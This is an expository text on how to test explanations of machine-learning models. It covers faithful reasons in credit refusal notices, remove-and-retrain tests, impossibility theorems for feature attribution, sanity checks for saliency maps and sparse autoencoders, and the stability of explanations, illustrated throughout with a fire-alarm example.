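US law requires lenders to explain credit refusals faithfully. They must send a notice that states the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that this left the requirement in place.

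Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, then names those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that, for notices of a fixed length, this gives the same ranking as a variant of faithfulness correlation. Using the procedure therefore involves choosing a fidelity measure, which has to be justified.

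The purpose of the notices helps determine which reference profile to use. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving the loan, and it should help the applicant see what was missing. Both purposes favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, and one of the regulator's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but the researchers illustrate it with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

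It is less clear how an explanation should treat factors that act together. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley value | Drop in risk if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
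| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But if the credit utilization figure was a clerical error, correcting it would help more than fixing either named factor, and the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Removing either of the two factors that act together removes the whole effect, as in the alarm that takes the minimum of its readings. Ranking factors by their individual effects solves this case but fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad. Improving only one of them then changes nothing, as in the alarm that takes the maximum, so the notice would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking open. A lender with room for two reasons has to choose, but an auditor can ask for both columns of the table and look for factors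 that rank differently in them.

### Inputs the model has never seen

All these measures alter the input, and altered inputs may be unlike the training data. If the score then drops, the cause may be the loss of information the model needed or just the strangeness of the input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the second effect can be large. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour. A network that correctly classified 76.68% of the intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task.

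Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

A better map should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They tested the worst possible ranking, with those four at the bottom. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the 12 useless features were gone.

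On three large sets of photographs, heat maps from plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random choice of pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine several noisy maps, did far better. But ordinary SmoothGrad, which also combines several maps, did worse than a single map.

ROAR's basic limitation is that it tests networks other than the one the heat maps explain. Suppose an X-ray model relies on the word "portable" and the map correctly marks it. A new network trained without the word may learn to recognise the portable machine from another trace in the image. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct map would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant feature is removed, so they test several levels of removal.

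*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that retraining also lets a network infer the class from the location of the missing pixels. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The paper proposes a variant, ROAD, that removes the pixels differently.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that heat maps can also score better than they deserve. They blurred maps without using the model, the image or the label, so the blurring could not add information about the model. Blurring with a standard filter nevertheless improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the differences were small. This is probably because blurred maps cause connected patches of pixels to be removed. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining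 was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. A method can therefore rank higher on ROAR by producing smoother maps.

Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two features. Let the correct label always equal feature 1, and let the map be meant to name the feature the model relies on. If a bad model relies on feature 2, an accurate map names feature 2, and removing that feature leaves the label easy to predict from feature 1. A map that always names feature 1 contains no information about the model but gets a better ROAR score. ROAR measures how useful the removed features are for the task, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a useless feature needs a different test.

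Developers can avoid much of the problem by training the model on altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes this step in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that attributions predict the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and that the model was trained for the altered states used in the test. An assessor who receives a finished network cannot meet the second condition but can choose changes that also occur in practice. For the alarm, a sensor that reads 0 is an ordinary input, so the removal test is sound. For a photograph, replacing the watermark with the background from a similar photograph is better than painting it grey.

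### Attributions that add up

If fidelity measures depend so much on their details, it is tempting to rely on mathematical guarantees instead. Completeness is the best known of these, and SHAP and integrated gradients both have it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many questions it does not help. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear:

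- Complete: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average score over the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is the same as it would be for its own function alone.

Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly will raise or lower the score, and has only the attributions to go by. The theorem states that

chance of recognising the hardest rising model + chance of recognising the hardest falling model ≤ 1

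Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of interpreting the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the input, such as whether or not the score changes with a given feature.

A model with a single feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare two models:

Model P: score = x

Model Q: score = 4x up to x = 0.5, and 3 − 2x after that

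Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness the attribution must be 1 for both. Yet raising x above 1 raises P's score and lowers Q's. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because such a model may respond to only one of them.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not restrict its behaviour further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and the attributions give the right answer for them.

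Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether their theorem, which concerns the hardest cases, matters in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the score and whether the score was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are easier to dismiss than the tabular ones because the image tests treated single pixels as features, which is harsher than most questions auditors ask.

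They propose querying the model instead. To find out whether a feature matters near an input, the expert changes the feature many times and records the scores. In one of their examples, ten pixels contain a watermark, and the score cannot change faster than the pixels do. With about 20,000 evaluations, the expert can detect a sensitivity of more than 1% to a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this works for testing a specific suspicion but not for a general search.

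Later work has extended the result more than it has contradicted it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation narrows down the model's predictions for other inputs. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative in this sense if the model can be any differentiable function, and that SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it can be any decision tree. All four become informative when the model is known to be simple enough, for example if its slopes and curvature are small or its tree is shallow. Auditors can therefore ask the developer for a limit on how fast the score can change, which makes an explanation more useful and which a developer can sometimes provide.

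*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated. It criticizes the theorem for making attribution look difficult only for complicated models. The paper recommends attributing scores to groups of features. For the fire alarm, a score of 1 for smoke and heat together is correct, whereas any division of that score between the two sensors mispredicts the effect of at least one removal. However, someone has to find the right groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a separate conflict for correlated features, between the faithfulness, stability and completeness of a ranking.

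*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions the axioms, including completeness and linearity. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attribution methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Their view is reasonable if the methods are treated as definitions. But if an auditor asks whether a diagnosis would change without the watermark, that question has a right answer that doesn't depend on the choice of axioms.

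### Tests with a known answer

Testers can avoid many of these difficulties by using a model whose logic they already know. Stefanowski reports such an experiment by Riccardo Guidotti. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules. Attribution methods missed relevant features and gave others the wrong weight. Stefanowski concludes that a surrogate's agreement with the model's outputs can be a misleading guide to whether the explanation is correct. The alarm example illustrates this, since attributions of 5 and −4 reproduce the score perfectly.

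*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies the idea inside language models by testing attributions to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The researchers made minimal edits to words that express sentiment, so they knew what had changed in each text, and checked whether the attributions recovered the effects on individual features. The attributions did so better than chance when the edit inserted a word, but not when it removed one. An auditor who tested only insertions would have missed the failure on removals. The attributions explained the output of a probe on the model's activations, so the result does not directly show how well SHAP would explain the language model's own answers.

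A network trained on data generated from a formula may not learn that formula, yet many tests treat the formula as the truth about the network. If smoke and heat always occur together in the training data, a network can imitate the alarm perfectly while using only the smoke reading. An explanation that assigns no importance to heat would then be right about the network but would be scored as wrong. The tester can rule this out by training on data in which the two readings vary separately and checking the network on every combination, or by writing the model by hand.

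Handwritten models are small, so success on them does not guarantee success on a large network. Failure is more informative, since a method that misdescribes a model with two sensors is unlikely to do better with thousands of features that interact in the same way. An expert can program the maximum, average and minimum alarms in a few lines and check whether a method distinguishes them before using it in an audit. A related check is to run the method on a randomised model, which has learned nothing.

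## Null tests for explanation methods

A null test runs an explanation method on a model that has learned nothing, such as a network with random weights. If the method returns much the same explanation for a trained network as for the random one, the explanation contains no information about what the trained network learned.

A deliberately bad explanation method for the fire alarm returns the two sensor readings as attributions, so if smoke reads 1 and heat reads 0.2, smoke gets 1 and heat gets 0.2. This looks sensible for the alarm that takes the larger reading, because smoke alone sets its score. But the method gives the same attributions for the alarm that takes the smaller reading, where heat alone sets the score. An expert who tried the method on only one alarm could easily miss that it ignores the model.

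Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to document a null test, which they call a sanity check, and to justify its design and test data. In their example, the tester retrains an image classifier on random labels and compares its heat maps with those of the original model. If the maps are very similar, the method is probably acting more like an edge detector than explaining the model's decisions. They add that the method should ideally give no meaningful explanation for inputs far outside the application's domain, such as examples of a class the model never learned.

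### Randomised weights and randomised labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two classic tests, and the catalog refers to it for guidance. The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time while the others stay intact, or cumulatively from the output layer down until the whole network is random. The label test shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new images, so a map that looks the same for it and for a network trained on the correct labels cannot explain how images relate to those labels.

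The researchers ran the tests on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were random, and they still marked most of the digit after training on random labels. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

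The results for integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input depended on how one compared the maps. For example, if four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and the trained network's gradient is (3, −1, 2, −1), multiplying the gradient by the input gives (0, 0, 2, −1). If the random network's gradient is (−2, 2, −1, 2), the result is (0, 0, −1, 2). The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.78 when signs are ignored, because both then highlight the last two pixels, but −1 when signs are kept. Over many pixels, random signs largely cancel out, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same for integrated gradients. Yet a person could still make out the photographed bird in the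 maps, because the input supplies its outline.

An edge detector, which uses no model and no training data, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation. Such pictures can be convincing because an object's edges often match what a viewer expects the model to use.

### Objections to the tests

A method can fail a null test because of the input the tester chose. When both sensors read 1, the maximum, average and minimum alarms all have the same Shapley values. A tester who swapped one alarm for another at this input would conclude that Shapley values ignore the model. That conclusion would be wrong, because when only the smoke sensor is on, smoke's value is 1 for the maximum alarm, 0.5 for the average and 0 for the minimum.

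In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the weight test because similar maps may be right for both the trained and the random network. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network may respond mainly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients marked the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

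Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. They also conclude that if both methods pass a carefully designed test, the test may be too weak to help choose between them.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score. Testers often compare two maps, A and B, with a similarity index that contains the factor

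(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a constant. If both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.8 and C is very small, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and the factor is close to 0, which counts as the best possible result. The test therefore favours noisy methods, and gradients are noisy.

Their other objection is that randomising a network from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the first layer of an alarm's network ignores a humidity sensor, no change to later layers can make the score depend on humidity. A faithful method must give humidity an attribution of 0 before and after randomisation, so part of the explanation should stay the same. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network,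 its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and a faithful explanation should reflect that correlation.

Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly on the weight test. But they clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients on a removal test, which blurs the regions a map ranks highest and measures the drop in the score. This does not settle which methods are better, since Song and colleagues found that smoother maps can do well on removal tests without containing more information about the model.

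Neither group of critics disputes that an explanation of a model has to depend on the model. The weight test remains useful for catching methods whose output barely depends on it, but it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass. Testers can avoid the known faults by keeping the signs of the attributions, randomising the whole network as well as its upper layers, and including a task where the trained network must ignore part of the input. Running a method twice on the trained model shows whether it returns different noise each time, but doesn't expose noise in plain gradients, which are identical on every run.

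### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations, so a null test can randomise the dictionary instead of the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after a test on artificial activations with known features.

Each activation in the artificial data combined, on average, about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Four types of autoencoder were tested on recovering these directions, each with the right dictionary size and the right target for the number of active features. When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.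 When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. The researchers therefore trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

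- Frozen decoder: the feature directions stay random, and the autoencoder learns only when to use them.
- Frozen encoder: random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to, and the autoencoder learns the activation thresholds and the directions.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions may move, but only up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

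They used four measures. Explained variance measures how well the features reconstruct the model's activations. To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Probing measures how well the single most useful feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering another, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the language spoken in Paris.

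On interpretability, the trained autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best frozen version 0.87, where guessing would give 0.5. The other results for BatchTopK, with 160 active features, were:

| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

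Korznikov and colleagues summarise the comparison as 0.69 for frozen autoencoders against 0.72 for trained ones on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each frozen score comes from the frozen version that did best on that measure, and no single frozen version matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two autoencoder types, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

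The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, because training can still move the dictionary considerably towards real features. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any given feature f. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f is within the permitted 37 degrees of r, yet its cosine similarity with f is 0.6. Raising the minimum cosine similarity with r to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with f to about 0.31. The causal editing score then falls only to 0.68, which is harder to attribute to movement towards real features. With completely random directions, it falls to 0.55.

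The experiment undermines the measures more than the autoencoders, and the researchers call it a critique of current evaluation methods. An interpretability score of 0.90 is less impressive when a partly random dictionary gets 0.87. The researchers suspect that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They advise training all three frozen versions on the same data, repeating the training with several random seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. An auditor who receives an autoencoder with high scores can ask for these gaps.

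### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise give about 50 significant results.

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activity that correlated significantly with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted the sentiment with some success. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because random layers still pass on information about the words in a sentence, and the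 words can be enough to guess the sentiment.

The remedy is to compare the trained model with many randomised copies instead of with guessing:

p = (1 + number of randomised models that score at least as high) / (1 + number of randomised models)

With 20 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. An auditor who tests 12 layers and corrects for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by 12 needs at least 239 randomised models to reach a p-value of 0.05/12, or 1/240.

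Méloux and colleagues used 100 randomised models in each of three experiments. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small model, probes predicted where places are on the map. The word embeddings fed into its first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better. The layers that failed the test may still contain the information, but the test does not show that training those layers added any.

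Randomised models catch some errors and miss others. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result varies with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the expert did not correct for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
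- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the expert measures one thing and reports another, for instance by finding information with a probe and concluding that the model uses it.

They propose treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. The expert states which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation is then

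average, over the questions, of the distance between the model's answer and the explanation's answer

The expert reports the explanation's error with its uncertainty and compares it with the error under stated alternatives, such as randomised models. Probe accuracy and circuit faithfulness both fit this scheme, which makes their hidden assumptions easier to compare. Méloux and colleagues call the scheme tentative and exempt exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses. Experts can follow the reporting rules without using the formal notation.

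### When several explanations fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of the four problems, and their example translates directly to the fire alarm. Suppose every fire in a building produces both smoke and heat, so the two sensors always agree. An expert who has only the building's records wants to know which readings the alarm uses. Each explanation below predicts the score from the readings it names and treats any other reading as 0:

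| | Fire | No fire | No fire, smoke reading set to 1 | No fire, heat reading set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual alarm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "It uses smoke" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "It uses heat" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "It uses the larger of the two" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations match the building's records perfectly. Preferring simpler explanations rules out the correct one and leaves two wrong ones, with no reason to choose between them. More records would not help either. An inspector could rule out both wrong explanations by setting one reading at a time, for example with a can of test smoke.

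A comparison with randomised alarms would not reveal the problem, since both wrong explanations fit the real alarm perfectly and would fit most random ones badly. In a large network, the expert also doesn't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Redundant parts can take over when one is switched off, and which parts do so may depend on the input. This may be one reason Li and Subramani found such different circuits for the same task when they used two methods. Until an intervention distinguishes the candidates, an honest report lists every explanation that fits.

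### Choosing a null model

Passing a null test shows that an explanation depends on whatever the test removed, but the explanation can still be wrong. For example, a gradient map with every sign reversed changes exactly as much as the original when the weights change, so it passes whenever the original does, even though it gets the direction of every effect wrong. A test on a model with known logic, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists separately as a "white box check", would expose this error.

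Developers can also design a method with the test in mind. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose maps go almost blank when any layer is randomized. A blank map is sensible for a random network, but it is not evidence that the trained network's map is correct.

A fitting null model lacks the thing the explanation claims to have found and keeps as much as possible of everything else. Different claims therefore need different null models:

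| Null model | What a clear difference from it supports |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The explanation depends on training, not just on the input and the architecture |
| Later layers random, word embeddings kept | The trained layers add something to what the words already contain |
| One block of layers random | The explanation depends on what this block learned |
| Network trained on shuffled labels | The explanation depends on how inputs relate to correct labels |
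| Partly trained version of the model | The explanation depends on something learned later in training |
| Random feature directions | The learned dictionary does better than an arbitrary one |
| Random set of components of the same size and type | The named components matter more than others like them |

Random guessing is almost always too easy a baseline for a probe, because beating it can give the model credit for information already in the input. A random network can be too easy as well. If an expert claims that a language model has a circuit for addition, showing that the circuit outperforms a random network is little evidence, since a random network cannot add. Ablating other components of the trained model is a harder and more relevant comparison.

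Compute also limits the choice of null test. The catalog's random-label example requires training a second model, which an assessor can do for a small classifier but would struggle to do for a large language model. Méloux and colleagues point out that randomising one block or shuffling a probe's labels doesn't require retraining the model.

Some claims justify training a new model for comparison. Suppose a heat map suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on the word "portable". A classifier trained on the same images with the word covered is a better comparison than a random network, which has learned nothing about X-rays. If the method marks the word in a test image just as strongly for this new classifier, the original map is not good evidence that the first classifier learned to rely on the word.

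## Stability of explanations

An explanation has to change when someone randomises the model, but it should not change for no good reason. Its stability is how little it changes under a stated change that should not matter. Four such changes come up in practice, and stability under one of them does not guarantee stability under another:

| What changes | Common measure | Possible reasons for an unstable result |
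|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Local Lipschitz estimate | A fault in the method, or a model whose behaviour switches nearby |
| Nothing, but the method runs again | Agreement across runs | Random sampling in the method |
| The explanation method | Top-k overlap | The methods answer different questions |
| The model, through retraining | Rank correlation or flip rate | The new model relies on different features |

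Some researchers use "stability" differently. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), a selection of features is stable if adding a few more features rarely changes the prediction. This property is closer to sufficiency, which is a measure of fidelity.

### Similar inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed an early measure in 2018, the local Lipschitz estimate. It compares the explanation E(x) with the explanations of nearby inputs x′:

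L(x) = largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all x′ near x

A value of 20 means that some small change in the input changes the explanation by 20 times as much. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires this ratio to stay below a fixed constant for every pair of inputs in a neighbourhood.

The fire alarm whose score is the larger of its smoke and heat readings shows how much two methods can differ. With a baseline of 0, if smoke reads at least as high as heat, the Shapley values are smoke − heat/2 for smoke and heat/2 for heat. If heat reads higher, they are smoke/2 for smoke and heat − smoke/2 for heat.

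| Smoke, heat | Gradient | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.95 | 1 and 0 | 0.525 and 0.475 |
| 0.95, 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
| Change in explanation / change in input | 20 | 1 |

If the readings differ by 0.01 instead of 0.05, the gradient's ratio rises to 100, and it has no upper limit. The ratio for the Shapley values never exceeds 1.15. Yet the gradient is right both times, because the score depends only on the higher reading. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the general objection that the measure cannot be used to distinguish an erratic method from a model whose behaviour really changes nearby.

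Testers also have to choose between measuring the average change and the worst one, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes. The worst change can be much larger than the average. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues defined an explanation as fragile if someone can construct an input that looks the same to a person and gets the same prediction but a very different explanation, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026). People can also manipulate explanations, including those from LIME and SHAP.

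*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) tests average-case stability on models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The researchers added slight random noise to 30 test cases, ten times each, and scored the similarity of the explanations, with 1 meaning no change. On a random forest, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. On a neural network, LIME scored higher, with 0.738 against 0.694 for SHAP. The researchers suspect that sampling explains much of this, since SHAP has an exact algorithm for trees but has to sample for a network. A tester can check by running the method twice on the unchanged input and comparing the difference between those runs with the difference after adding noise.

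In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model stays active when someone rewords the input text without changing its meaning. Their autoencoders keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. As dictionary size and k both grew across a series of autoencoders for GPT-2, the rate fell from 99.8% to 95.6% for common features and from 65.0% to 58.5% for rare ones.

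A separate test showed that k was responsible. Raising it from 32 to 128 cut the rate for rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Rare features often score just above the cutoff, so a slight change in wording lets another feature displace them. A larger k also made the autoencoder better at reconstructing the model's activity, so a developer who tunes only for reconstruction can make rare features less reliable. Huang and colleagues add that some rare features may represent a particular wording, in which case they should disappear when the text is paraphrased.

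### When an explanation should change

A method that gave the same explanation for every input would be perfectly stable but useless. Something close to this happened in the Madagascar experiment. SHAP's highest stability score, 0.978, was for a boosted-tree model that made some predictions with almost complete certainty, and for some cases SHAP returned zero for all 83 features. Ralinirina and colleagues had to add a tiny constant to every attribution before they could calculate a score. Two all-zero explanations then count as identical and score a perfect 1.

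An explanation should also change when the reasons for an output change, even if the output does not. When the heat sensor comes on as well as the smoke sensor, the alarm's score stays at 1, but the Shapley values change from 1 for smoke and 0 for heat to 0.5 for each. A method that gave the same explanation in both cases would not show that heat alone could now keep the alarm sounding.

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation or in its output. This helps a tester judge whether a change in the explanation was justified. But comparing with the output works poorly for the alarm, because its output stays at 1 and any change in the explanation looks infinitely large relative to zero change in the output.

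Some explanations have to change abruptly between similar inputs if they are always to show people how to get a better outcome. Suppose a machine passes inspection at 10 degrees or below and at 30 degrees or above, and its operator can change the temperature by at most 10 degrees. To pass, the operator has to cool the machine if it is at 19 degrees and heat it if it is at 21. If the attribution for temperature is negative for "cool" and positive for "heat", and changes smoothly between the two, it must be zero somewhere in between, where the operator would get no advice even though cooling or heating would work. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for any way of measuring what counts as an improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both point to an improvement wherever one is within reach and change continuously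 with the input.

According to the Fraunhofer catalog, a heat map should also weaken as distortion of the image lowers the model's confidence. Methods whose attributions add up to the score meet this expectation automatically. If the alarm's readings fade from 1 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.2, its score falls from 1 to 0.4 and the Shapley values fall from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient stays at 1 and 0, which is still correct. Software that gives the strongest attribution in every map the brightest colour would hide the fall in the Shapley values, because their proportions stay the same, so a tester should compare the numbers. If a model remains confident about a badly distorted image, a faithful map may remain strong too.

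A further question in the catalog is whether the accuracy of an explanation rises and falls with the model's confidence. There is little reason to assume that it does. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) tested whether confidence can separate good explanations from bad ones. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen good explanation belongs to a more confident prediction than a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. The results on three datasets were 0.62, 0.58 and 0.24. On the last, which concerned sleep stages, more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. However, a good explanation in this experiment had to be plausible as well as faithful and stable, so some of the bad ones may have accurately described a model that works in strange ways.

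### A second run

LIME and most SHAP software rely on random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can differ. One way to estimate the alarm's Shapley values is to put the sensors in random order many times. When both sensors read 1, the estimate for smoke is the share of orders in which smoke came first, and

standard deviation of the estimate = 0.5 / √(number of orders)

With 100 orders this is 0.05, and with 10,000 it is 0.005. The estimates become more stable, but because the two true values are equal, each sensor still has an even chance of ranking higher, however many orders the software tries. Fixing the random seed makes every run identical but no more accurate, so a tester should vary the seed and report the spread.

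In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads compared this noise with the effect of retraining. They used a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs, and counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. When they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on a single network with different background records each time, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 records and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. More computing can reduce the instability caused by the choice of background records, but not the instability caused by retraining.

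### Another method

Two methods can also disagree about the same model and input. Krishna and colleagues documented this in 2022 as the "disagreement problem". A common measure is top-k overlap, for which Apicella and colleagues give the formula

top-k overlap = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Two lists of five features that share three have an overlap of 0.6. The measure that Li and Subramani used for circuits gives 3/7, or 0.43, for the same lists. If a model has 20 features, two random lists of five have an average overlap of 0.25 by the first measure, so a tester should report this chance level alongside the result.

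When two explanation methods disagree, often neither is wrong, because they answer different questions. With readings of 1 and 0.95, the alarm's gradient is nonzero only for smoke, while the Shapley values divide the credit almost equally, and both are correct. Averaging several methods or taking a vote among them would mix answers to different questions. Agreement between methods also proves little. Shapley values and surrogate slopes agreed with each other on the maximum, average and minimum alarms, but their results didn't distinguish the three alarms.

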